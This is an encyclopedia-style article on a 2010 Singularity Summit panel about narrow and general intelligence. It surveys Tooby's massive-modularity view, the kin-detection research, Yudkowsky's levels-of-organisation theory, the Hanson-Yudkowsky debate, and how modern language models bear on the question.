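# The 2010 Singularity Summit panel on narrow and general intelligence

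## The panel, its four speakers and what was reported of it

"Narrow and General Intelligence" was a panel discussion held in San Francisco in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of technology. The four speakers were John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist; Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory and dangers of AI. They discussed whether general intelligence is a single real capacity or a loose name for many specialised ones. Psychologists have argued over this since the early twentieth century. AI researchers have the same argument, because anyone who wants to build a machine with abilities as broad as a human's must decide whether to look for one general method or assemble many separate skills.

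Little writing about the panel exists. An audio recording survives, and the later references are mostly listings of the title and the speakers.

### The 2010 Summit

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation in California, founded the Summit in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The Institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the event's history on its archive page, *Singularity Summit*. The first Summit took place at Stanford University. From 2009 the event alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, with about 25 speakers over two days and, by the organiser's count, regular audiences of more than 800.

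The conference took its name from an idea of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author. In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge used "Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected to mean "a throwing away of all the previous rules". Reason (2007), reporting on the second Summit, described the Institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans.

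The 2010 summit ran on 14 and 15 August at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco, according to an announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010). An invitation posted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2010) advertised more than twenty speakers in a 1,100-seat ballroom. Tickets cost $485 if booked by the start of July and $685 at the door. Tooby's curriculum vitae (2023) dates the panel to 15 August, the second day.

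The panel was slightly outside that year's advertised theme. In the Singularity Institute's press release of 2 June, *The Singularity Summit* (2010), the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, announced a shift towards neuroscience, bioscience and cognitive enhancement. The release listed a researcher on parrot intelligence, a scientist who had bred smarter mice and a pioneer of wearable computers, but did not name any of the four panellists.

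### One ability or several

Suppose a person learns to play chess and also learns to cook. One could say that she used a single ability for both, which let her remember what worked, plan several steps ahead, and notice and correct mistakes. One could also say that she used several different abilities. Chess requires a sense of space and skill at guessing what an opponent intends, while cooking requires taste, smell, a sense of what is safe to eat and a good deal of manual control. On this second account, "intelligence" is rather like "athleticism", a word that fairly summarizes what someone can do but doesn't refer to a separate organ of the body.

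General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones the system was not built or evolved for. Chess is a good test because no ancestral human had to play it. A specialised program, which psychologists also call a module, is a mental mechanism that natural selection shaped to solve one family of problems, such as recognising kin. Such a program can still learn, but only about its own kind of problem.

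AI researchers make a similar distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI is built for one task. For example, a chess program of the 1990s could beat nearly every human player but could do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has roughly human breadth of ability. A year before the panel, Goertzel opened the first summer school on AGI with a lecture on this contrast, *AGI versus Narrow AI* (Goertzel, 2009). He gave a history of the field, then turned to the difference between general and "task-focused" systems.

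The two accounts of the chess-playing cook could both be true. Her mind might produce one general ability from several specialised parts, arranged so that she can put them to new uses. At least two of the panellists, Yudkowsky and Goertzel, had published or promoted views roughly like this before the panel.

### The four speakers

Tooby trained as a biological anthropologist at Harvard and taught at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he directed the Center for Evolutionary Psychology with his long-time collaborator, the psychologist Leda Cosmides. The two helped found evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain the human mind by the problems that ancestral hunter-gatherers had to solve. In 1992 they edited one of the field's central books, *The Adapted Mind*, with the anthropologist Jerome Barkow. Tooby and Cosmides had already addressed the panel's question in a 1988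 conference paper, "Domain general or domain specific?", and in December 2009 they spoke at a National Academy of Sciences colloquium on "Whence intelligence?".

Goertzel was the panellist most closely tied to building AGI. The year after the panel, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) listed him as head of the AI software company Novamente, the bioinformatics company Biomind and OpenCog, an open-source attempt at AGI. According to the introduction to *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he had also founded the conference series on AGI. His timetable was ambitious. At the 2009 Summit, The New Atlantis (2009) reported, he recalled a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and remarked that he now had seven left.

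Legg had spent the years before 2010 working on how to define intelligence for machines very unlike humans. He worked with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter while at a research institute near Lugano, Switzerland. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted what they took to be the essential features and expressed these in a mathematical formula. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described a talk in London that Legg finished with a scenario for the early 2020s. Later in 2010, Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, another speaker at that year's Summit.

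Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which hosted the summit, and worked there as a research fellow on how to make advanced AI safe. In 2009 he had started LessWrong, a site for essays and discussion about human reasoning. His most detailed work on the panel's subject was *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which described general intelligence as a large system of interdependent, internally specialised processes.

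That paper connects most of the people on the stage. In it, Yudkowsky placed his theory within the "Integrated Causal Model", Tooby and Cosmides's proposal for joining psychology and the social sciences to evolutionary biology. Tooby was the only panelist from outside AI, and Yudkowsky had been using his work for years when they sat next to each other on the panel. Yudkowsky wrote the paper for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin, which had the working title *Real AI* and came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. The LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* page credits Legg and Mark Gubrud with introducing that term.

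### What the four brought to the discussion

Only two of the four speakers, Tooby and Legg, gave talks close to the panel's topic. Tooby's talk, which his curriculum vitae also credits to Cosmides, was about whether the design principles of natural intelligence could bring breakthroughs in AI. Legg's was about measuring intelligence. Goertzel spoke about using AI against ageing, and Yudkowsky about humanism and the future. An index on LessWrong, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, lists the panel directly after Legg's and Tooby's talks. If the index follows the order of the programme, as it seems to, the audience heard those two talks just before the discussion.

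In his talk, Legg tried out an intelligence test for machines on a program called Monte Carlo AIXI, according to Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post from two days later. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run in full. Monte Carlo AIXI approximates it by sampling possible futures at random.

Tooby came to the panel with doubts about the whole project of all-purpose AI. The year before, in *The Great Pivot*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, he had written that the goal of a generally intelligent machine "keeps retreating as fast as it is approached" (Tooby, 2009). Readers of that essay would have expected him to be the panel's opponent of general intelligence.

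Yudkowsky's published view was closer to Tooby's than that suggests. His 2002 paper described general intelligence as built from internally specialised processes, and someone who believes in specialised programs can accept such processes. If the two men disagreed, it would more likely be about whether these processes, working together, give humans a single ability that reaches well beyond the problems their ancestors faced.

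Goertzel's earlier statements put him between the two positions. At the 2009 Summit he had described his approach as integrative, combining different possible routes to AGI. The LessWrong Wiki also associates him with designs that mix different types of modules, only some of which work with explicit symbols. Such a design could appeal to believers in specialised programs because of its modules, and to believers in general intelligence because of its aim. If Goertzel put this view forward on the panel, either side would have found it hard to attack.

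Earlier writings and separate talks do not show how the four answered one another on the panel. It is unclear whether Tooby granted that humans have one general capacity, or only that humans can do things no other primate can. It is also unclear whether or why Legg brought up his program, Monte Carlo AIXI. It could serve as evidence that a single method can learn many different tasks, which would count against Tooby's view, or merely illustrate a mathematical definition of "general". The four may not have used "general intelligence" in the same sense, so any agreement or disagreement between them would be hard to interpret. Their arguments can be found in the talks that Tooby and Legg gave at the Summit and in what all four wrote before and after it.

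### Other coverage and later references

The blog The Speculist covered the Summit live, and Fight Aging!'s *A Selection of Singularity Summit 2010 Coverage* (2010) lists four of its posts covering the second day from morning to evening. One of them very likely described the panel, but the posts no longer turn up in web searches. Bayesian Investor called Legg's talk the most interesting of the Summit but did not mention the panel he took part in.

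Video of the panel went online in a batch of twelve recordings. Viewers' comments on the batch were mostly about camera work and playback trouble. MIRI's archive still lists an audio file for the panel but no transcript, although it has transcripts of the talks by Hassabis, Vassar and Yudkowsky from the same year. Volunteers began transcribing old Summit talks in 2011 and 2012, and divided the work in the comments under the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. One went through the 2009 talks in order and others chose what interested them, but none claimed this panel.

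The later references are mostly brief listings. The archive and the index give the title and the speakers' names. Tooby's curriculum vitae adds the date and mentions that he stayed for a workshop on applications at the Singularity Institute the next day. Goertzel's long list of his recorded talks and interviews includes his lecture on ageing from that weekend but not the panel.

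## Tooby's case that intelligence is a collection of specialised programs

Tooby thought that AI researchers were looking for a kind of intelligence that hardly exists in nature. In his 2009 essay for Edge, he blamed the failure to build an all-purpose machine on the assumption that the best methods of reasoning work on any subject. He wrote that people and animals mostly use methods that each work on one subject. Cosmides and Tooby had already given a longer version of the argument in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), with some concessions that Tooby left out of the essay.

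### Why a general method is a weak one

A method that has to work on every problem can use only what is true of every problem. Logic is the extreme case. From "if P, then Q" and "P", anyone can conclude "Q". This works whatever P and Q stand for, because the rule contains no information about any particular subject. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, has the same limitation. A doctor can use it to work out how far to trust a diagnosis after a test result, but not to decide which diagnoses to consider.

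A method with so little information soon faces more possibilities than any brain or computer can search. This problem is called combinatorial explosion, because each added choice multiplies the number of possibilities. Suppose a robot can take ten actions at each step and must find the best plan. There are 100 plans of two steps and 10 billion plans of ten steps. A computer that checks a million plans a second needs almost three hours for the ten-step plans, about 32 years for fifteen steps and about three million years for twenty. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a machine ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead in the same time. But if the robot has enough information about its problem to rule out eight of the ten actions at every step, only about a million twenty-step plans remain, and the computer can check them in about a second.

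Tooby believed that natural selection supplies this kind of knowledge by building programs around facts that hold in only one domain. For example, two solid objects cannot occupy the same place, and young infants already show surprise when one seems to pass through another. Without that expectation, a baby would have to consider every imaginable set of physical laws.

Something has to rule out the eight useless actions, but it need not be natural selection. A general method that learned from experience which actions to ignore would also avoid the explosion. Cosmides and Tooby therefore needed further reasons to think that evolution had to build the knowledge in.

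One of their reasons was that experience can teach an animal how to get something but not what counts as success, and that success in choosing food is quite different from success in choosing a mate. They imagined an engineer who designs a woman with only the standards for picking nutritious food. Asked to choose a partner, she might choose a giant chocolate bar. They concluded that the mind needs at least one program for every domain with its own standard of success, which they thought could mean hundreds or even thousands.

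Another reason was that people can lack one mental ability and still have others. In studies that Cosmides and Tooby cited, three-year-olds who saw a character looking at one of four sweets understood that he wanted that one. People with autism could say which sweet he was looking at, but guessed at random which one he wanted. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, were good at inferring other people's mental states but had trouble learning simple spatial tasks. If one general ability handled both inferring mental states and learning spatial tasks, it would be hard to explain how a person could lack either and still have the other.

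Massive modularity is the thesis that most of the mind, including reasoning, consists of specialised programs. It seems to imply that people are inflexible, since a program for one problem is no use for another. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby answered this objection with an idea from the nineteenth-century psychologist William James, who thought that humans behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts. Each instinct solves its own kind of problem, so a mind with more instincts can solve more kinds of problems.

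### Kin detection

Tooby mentioned the recognition of close relatives in the Edge essay and again in his Summit talk. People evolved to need this ability for two reasons. The first is to know whom to help. According to *Kin Detection*, a web page by Tooby's research group, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, a gene for helping a relative can spread if r × B > C, where C is the reproduction the helper loses, B is the reproduction the relative gains, and r is the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene. For full siblings r is one half, so the gene can spread when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. The second reason is to avoid inbreeding, because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene.

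Nobody can see another person's DNA, so a kin detector would have to rely on indirect signs. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that it uses two. One is seeing one's mother care for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling but available only to older children. The other is the number of years two children live together while growing up. An unconscious process, the kinship estimator, combines these cues into a single quantity for each familiar person, the kinship index. A high index makes someone more willing to help that person and more disgusted by the thought of sex with them.

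They also argued that a child could not simply learn which signs go with relatedness, because to do so it would already have to know who its relatives were. This fills the gap in the argument from combinatorial explosion, at least for kinship, since experience alone could hardly supply this knowledge.

To test the model, Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people, mostly in their late teens and early twenties. One group of 154 counted the favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and rated their willingness to donate a kidney. Another group of 186 ranked 19 acts, including sex between a consenting brother and sister, by how wrong they considered them. Others reported how disgusted they would be by sexual contact with their own sibling.

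For younger siblings, who cannot have seen an older one as a newborn, the years spent living together predicted altruism, disgust and moral disapproval to a similar degree. For older siblings who had seen their mother with the baby, the years together made no difference. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology reports that it took 14 to 16 years of living together to produce feelings as strong as those in siblings who had seen their mother with the newborn.

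Only older siblings could have both cues, so Lieberman and colleagues used their answers to compare the two:

| Response | Cue | Correlation | With the other cue held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (128 sibling pairs) | Mother with newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Altruism (128 sibling pairs) | Years together | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Moral opposition to incest (30 people) | Mother with newborn | 0.31 | 0.26 |
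| Moral opposition to incest (30 people) | Years together | 0.18 | 0.01 |

When the better cue was present, the weaker one had no effect on either altruism or sexual aversion. If each cue acted on feelings directly, their effects should have added up, so Lieberman and colleagues took this as evidence for a single estimator behind both feelings. Conscious belief seemed to matter less than the cues, since years of living together predicted both feelings even towards siblings whom people knew to be adopted or step-siblings.

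The effects are modest. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in altruism. Some 84% of the older siblings had seen their mother with the newborn, so the comparison depends on the small minority who had not. The study was also a survey, and Lieberman and colleagues accepted that some unidentified cue, closely tied to the two they measured, might be producing the effects.

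Later evidence is mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together had more influence than genetic relatedness, as the model predicts. But in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a small study, years spent with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement while years with an opposite-sex sibling did not. Lieberman and colleagues had found the reverse for moral judgement and used that result to rule out the possibility that years together merely reflect a stable or traditional family.

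Even if the kin detector were well established, it would support only part of Tooby's case. It regulates feelings towards a few people, so someone who believes in general intelligence can accept it. Chess and software engineering are harder for massive modularity to explain.

### Mosaic AI and the iron law of intelligence

Tooby concluded that AI engineers should stop looking for one general algorithm and instead build many "artificial idiot savants", each brilliant at one family of problems, and connect them in a network. He called the result a mosaic AI. Some of its parts would be copies of programs in the human mind, because the machine would need them to understand what people meant by a question or wanted from a request.

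Tooby (2015) put the theory behind this more strongly in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, arguing that any program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes its owner stupid about others. He reasoned that because the universe is vast and brains are tiny, a useful program has to compress information by discarding nearly all of it. What it discards for one purpose may be what another purpose requires. He concluded that there is no "master algorithm for general intelligence" to discover, and that general intelligence will not appear just because computers have enough transistors.

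The Cosmides and Tooby chapter illustrates this with colour vision. At sunset a banana reflects far more red light than yellow, but it still looks yellow, as it does at noon, because the visual system corrects for natural changes in daylight. Under the sodium lamps of a car park, red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown, because the assumptions that make the system work so well in daylight are wrong for a kind of light our ancestors never saw.

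Tooby admitted that a mosaic would be hard to build. The system has to detect when each program helps and when it does harm. Different programs store information in different forms, so the system also has to translate between them, and it needs rules for which program overrides which. Tooby had learned about this last problem halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling interfered with his need to climb to safety.

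### What Tooby granted

Tooby accepted that people can solve new problems. Cosmides and Tooby distinguished dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which can also use facts that are true only in a particular place or time, and they said that humans have both. Their example of improvisational intelligence was a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle. A program for that beetle cannot have evolved, since most humans never lived near it.

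They found this ability hard to explain. Evolution can only build programs for situations that recur over many generations, so the only options seemed to be "general ineptitude or narrow competences". They suspected that nobody could yet fully explain how humans avoided this limitation, but they suggested several parts of an explanation.

The first was to bundle many specialised programs together. General methods such as logic could then work inside the bundle, because the specialised programs would give them content and keep the number of possibilities small. The bundle could handle new situations as long as they were new combinations of familiar elements. A man, for example, is a physical object, an animal, a son and a person with beliefs, and each description activates a different set of programs.

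The mind would also need to keep track of where each fact applies. A person who learns that "the mushrooms here are edible" but forgets the word "here" may be killed by mushrooms three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby used the term "scope syntax" for the machinery that attaches such limits to information and stops a local fact from corrupting the rest of a person's knowledge.

These concessions put Tooby closer to the other panellists than his Edge essay suggests. He could agree that humans have a broad ability no other animal has, and disagree only about how the brain produces it.

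### Objections to massive modularity

The philosopher Richard Samuels identified a gap in the argument in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*. He compared massive modularity with a rival thesis, in which the mind has specialised bodies of knowledge but uses general mechanisms to reason with them. On this view, a person's extensive knowledge of faces, food and kin prevents the combinatorial explosion without a separate reasoning program for each. If the rival thesis is right, Tooby's argument shows only that minds need specialised knowledge, which is a weaker conclusion than massive modularity.

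Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, proposed that motives could do much to narrow the options a mind considers. A hungry child does not consider everything it could do. It looks for actions that might end the hunger, and it can use any method that finds one, however general. They added that the climate of the last million years changed so often and so unpredictably that selection would have favoured an ability to cope with novelty. Their animal example is the raven. Some ravens worked out quite suddenly how to get meat hanging from a perch on a long string, pulling the string up with the beak and holding each loop with a foot.

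Chiappe and MacDonald still agree with Tooby that a mind made only of general methods could not have evolved, and the motives in their account are evolved and specialised. They differ from Cosmides and Tooby mainly over how much the general part can do. Cosmides and Tooby thought it could do little without specialised programs around it.

Defenders of modularity also complain that critics attack a theory nobody holds. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as fast, automatic devices that take in one narrow kind of information and ignore everything else in the mind, a description that obviously does not fit reasoning. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, replied that evolutionary psychologists use "module" to mean only a mechanism with a specialised function, whether or not it is automatic or isolated from the rest of the mind.

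This reply relies on a wide definition of specialisation, which makes massive modularity easier to defend but means it rules out much less. Barrett and Kurzban count even working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, as a specialised system. Yet a mechanism that specialises in holding and combining information of any kind is very close to what believers in general intelligence had in mind.

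The best-known evidence for general intelligence is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The statistical dimension behind this pattern is called the general factor, or g. If the mind were a collection of separate programs, one might expect a person's scores to vary independently. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman recalled asking Tooby about general intelligence at a conference in 2006. Tooby chuckled and answered, "To heck if I know!"

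A modularist can answer that the general factor describes differences between people, while massive modularity describes the design they share. Old cars tend to have worse brakes, lights and engines than new ones, even though these are separate parts. In the same way, harmful mutations might affect many mental programs at once and produce a general factor in a mind with no general ability. The alternative explanation, which would be worse for Tooby's case, is that most difficult tasks draw on some of the same mechanisms. Kaufman thinks that both happen.

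In a study published the year after the panel, Kaufman and three colleagues tested the question with a puzzle that modularists had used to support their view. People must decide which cards to turn over to see whether someone has broken a rule. Only 10 to 20% usually get it right with abstract letters and numbers, but the figure can rise above 75% in a familiar setting. Cosmides had attributed such differences to a specialised program for detecting cheats.

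In the new study, people again did much better on rules about danger and fair exchange than on arbitrary ones. But those with a higher general factor were more accurate on all three kinds of rule, though not significantly faster. General ability therefore seems to help even with problems for which evolution may have supplied a special program, as one would expect if people use both.

### The forecast about AI

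In 2009 Tooby predicted that all-purpose AI would remain elusive "for the foreseeable future", a forecast that has held up poorly. He died on 10 November 2023 (UC Santa Barbara, 2023), a year after ChatGPT's release made large language models famous. Engineers make these models by training a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then rewarding it for good answers. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove new theorems, translate between languages and discuss almost any subject, although nobody had built a separate program for each task and joined them together. Much of this success came from larger networks and more computing power, which Tooby had dismissed as a route to general intelligence.

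Tooby's premises have held up better than his forecast. A trained language model has absorbed a huge amount about particular subjects, which lets it ignore most of the possibilities that would overwhelm a blind search. Cosmides and Tooby were right that a system rich in content beats one without it. But Tooby was wrong about where the content could come from, since one general training method can extract it from text. His own theory should perhaps have made him more open to this. On his account, natural selection produced programs for vision and kinship, even though it is a single, simple process that contains no information about either.

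Two arguments still favour Tooby's view. Humans wrote the training text, so a model may be copying the shortcuts of evolved minds instead of developing its own. Many large models also contain specialised parts. A "mixture of experts" model, for example, sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. However, these parts specialise during training, and the divisions between them need not match anything a person would call a domain.

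Outside tools are closer to what Tooby had in mind. A language model that can use a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for factual questions is part of a system that is partly a mosaic. But the general model still decides when a tool would help and translates the results, which are the problems Tooby expected to be so hard. Current models also have uneven skills, and may solve a difficult problem and then fail at an easy one. This fits Tooby's iron law, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the law, getting better at one thing means getting worse at another, whereas a model can be uneven and still beat its predecessor at everything.

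Some AI researchers still argue for specialisation. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that even humans do not have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, they point out, but he plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning or search method is best for every problem. They argue that a system that concentrates its limited resources on a few tasks will beat one that spreads them over all tasks.

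Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, even if it isn't the best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but the theorem covers every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern. The problems people care about share a good deal of structure, which a single method might exploit.

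Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that can learn new tasks quickly, whereas Tooby proposed designing the specialists one by one. They recommend starting with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data. Language models get most of their knowledge this way.

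## Yudkowsky's case that humans have something more general

Yudkowsky accepted most of Tooby's picture of the mind, but he used one of Tooby's premises, combinatorial explosion, to argue that specialised programs could not fully explain human intelligence. He had made this argument in writing before the panel, and he was still defending parts of it in 2025.

### What he took from Tooby

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* starts from Tooby and Cosmides's Integrated Causal Model, in which the mind's inherited mechanisms produce culture. They offered it as an alternative to what they called the Standard Social Science Model, in which the mind starts out almost blank and culture fills it.

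Nine years before the panel, Yudkowsky forcefully defended Tooby's ideas against Goertzel, another future panellist. Yudkowsky had claimed that an amateur who had read *The Adapted Mind* was a better guide to whether the brain has specialised parts than any academic from the "soft" social sciences. Goertzel called this "rather absurd". In a mailing-list message, *Re: Chunking intelligence functions*, Yudkowsky (2001) defended the claim and replied that Goertzel might not be free of the standard model himself.

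The paper also adopts the idea that complicated adaptations are nearly the same in every member of a species. Suppose an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and only 20% of the population carries each gene. The chance that someone has all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125. Evolution can hardly build on an organ that so few animals have, so each gene has to become common before others that depend on it can spread. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery all humans share and ignore the small differences that make one person cleverer than another. If he was right, they could learn little from the general factor.

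He also shared Tooby's distrust of simple explanations. In the same paper, he wrote that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", meaning that they kept looking for one principle behind all of intelligence, as physicists look for one equation behind many phenomena. Tooby later made a similar point when he said that there is no master algorithm to discover.

### The argument from unfamiliar tasks

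Around 2007, a reader of Yudkowsky's blog asked him whether Cosmides and Tooby were right about how far specialised programs dominate human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that they were closer to the truth than the standard model but had "swung the pendulum slightly too far". He described his 2002 paper as a reply to them, though he considered it incomplete in retrospect.

Yudkowsky argues that specialised programs, however many there are, cannot explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Compared with chimpanzees, humans can learn far more tasks that their ancestors never faced, and there are too many possible tasks for evolution to have supplied a program for each. This is the same combinatorial explosion that occurs with plans, applied to tasks.

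Yudkowsky still thought that the brain was modular and that some of its modules served a single domain. But he thought its division into components such as memory and category formation was more important. Each of these components does one job inside the mind, whatever the person is thinking about. He compared them to the heart, which pumps blood during every activity and is not specialised for running down prey.

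One way to test this comparison is to look at which abilities people lose. Someone who lost a specialised program would lose one ability, as in the cases of autism and Williams syndrome that Cosmides and Tooby cited, while someone who lost a component would be worse at almost everything. Severe damage to the hippocampus, which helps form memories, comes close to the second case because it leaves people unable to remember new facts and events on any subject. Since both kinds of deficit exist, the brain probably has both specialised programs and components.

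Yudkowsky used addition to illustrate how one component can cope with more cases than evolution could ever prepare for. A computer adds two 32-bit numbers with a small circuit that works on their digits. Programmers who didn't know about the circuit might try to store every answer separately, starting with "two and two make four". Each number has 2³² possible values, so their table would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. He suspected that AI researchers were making this mistake with common sense, by listing facts that people work out when they need them. For example, nobody has to memorise that a traveller who overtakes another on a direct road is now nearer the destination, because one can see this by picturing the road. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was somewhat unfair and didn't prove that AI had failed for this reason.

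### Five levels

The paper divides the mind into five levels, each of which depends on the one below. The first is neurons or, in a machine, code. The second is the senses, whose basic wiring is inherited. The third is concepts, which a person learns from experience and stores. The fourth is thoughts, which are temporary combinations of concepts. The fifth is deliberation, which uses sequences of thoughts to explain, plan or design something.

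Recognising butterflies is an example of how the lower levels work together. Evolution gave people a visual system that makes sense of the image and a way to form categories, so after seeing one butterfly they can recognise the next without any evolved knowledge of butterflies. The same abilities let them recognise bicycles and traffic lights.

For the higher levels, Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smooth edges. His mind had apparently taken the idea of a triangle, made it solid to fit the bulb, and rounded the corners because sharp glass cuts. This seemed to take less than a second. He offered the example as an illustration, not as evidence, of his point that no program for triangular light bulbs can have evolved, and that a mind able to combine these two concepts can combine countless others.

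Some of the components are fitted to the ancestral world. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the psychologist Roger Shepard. The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, which are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart because the way those surfaces reflect light varies along five to seven dimensions. But in 622 measurements taken in different weather and at different times of day, natural light varied along only three dimensions. Three kinds of receptor are therefore just enough to correct for changes in the light and keep an object's colour looking the same. Tooby could have used this example too, since it explains why the correction fails under the sodium lamps of a car park.

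A component can also be hard to tell from a specialised program. Yudkowsky cited evidence from brain damage that the brain area for recognising faces also helps people acquire very fine visual expertise in general, although it looks like a clear case of a program for one domain.

### Whether Tooby had already conceded the point

Cosmides and Tooby accepted the first premise when they wrote that humans have improvisational intelligence. They could resist the second, which rules out a separate program for every task, because they had proposed that people handle new situations by combining programs they already have. Twenty programs give more than a million possible combinations. Combinatorial explosion would then support Tooby's position, because a modest number of programs could cover an enormous number of tasks.

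Something still has to choose the right set, let the programs exchange information and supply the scope syntax that limits each fact to the situations where it holds. Because this machinery has to work on mushrooms, arrow poison and chess alike, it is a component in Yudkowsky's sense, although Cosmides and Tooby could call it one more specialised program. Barrett and Kurzban define "module" so widely that even the heart would be one.

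Much of the disagreement is therefore about words, and the rest matters mainly to engineers. Tooby wanted them to build a mosaic AI. Yudkowsky thought the second-worst error in AI was to confuse what designers can build in with what a system must learn, and he expected a hand-written butterfly detector to work less well than one learned from butterflies. Later work in machine learning has confirmed his view on this point.

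### Culture and the chimpanzee

The comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky only if the difference between them and humans lies in the brain. In a debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, the economist Robin Hanson denied that the difference was mostly in the brain. The question was whether the first group to achieve an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would quickly control much more of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. Yudkowsky said it would, partly because a small change in brain design seemed to have given humans such a large advantage over chimpanzees.

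Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but he thought culture brings only minor benefits until a species passes a threshold of support for it. Language let humans pass on what they knew more precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. Once past the threshold, humans could accumulate discoveries over generations, while chimpanzees stayed below it and could not copy enough to catch up.

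History gives this explanation some support. For most of the species' existence, humans had brains much like today's but lived by hunting and gathering, and they learned none of the trades now found in cities. A modern engineer depends on what thousands of earlier people worked out.

Yudkowsky's answer in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* was that apes had been given human culture and had not become scientists. He mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up human skills as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Chimpanzees also know things that people don't, such as how to fish ants out of a nest with a branch, but they don't do better than people in any field of science. Four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human, even though a human brain is, by his figure, only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's.

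Hanson answered part of this argument by noting that people have domesticated very few animal species and that most animals refuse orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. The absence of chimpanzees from the workforce may therefore be weak evidence about their intelligence. This reply is less effective against the example of Kanzi, who was cooperative and learned a good deal. Kanzi's case supports both sides, since he benefited from growing up among humans but came nowhere near a human child's abilities.

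Culture can explain why people today do things that people 50,000 years ago could not, but not why a child can absorb so much more of it than an ape can. Hanson's best reply would be that the child's advantage is itself fairly narrow, perhaps a talent for language and imitation, and that the breadth of human ability comes from the society the child learns from. Neither his evidence nor Yudkowsky's rules this out.

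Yudkowsky's own account has a gap too. Chimpanzees also remember things and form categories. He told the audience that chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas as human ones, and that five million years was too short a time for evolution to add much complicated machinery. If so, having these components cannot explain the difference between the two species any better than specialised programs can. The components would have to be larger in humans or work together in a new way. The 2002 paper describes human ancestors evolving more and more complex systems, each useful for some other reason, until evolution happened to "stumble across general intelligence", but it does not identify the last step.

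### One mechanism or several

If human breadth comes from general machinery, that machinery need not be a single mechanism, and Yudkowsky thought there were several. In 2011 he described the mind as a group of major systems that do different tasks and cooperate, and he guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights to understand it. He called the general factor "pretty weak evidence" for his view, and Hanson thought it was even weaker. Mental abilities might be correlated because clever people tend to have children with one another, because the abilities help each other, or because they all depend on some chemical resource in the brain.

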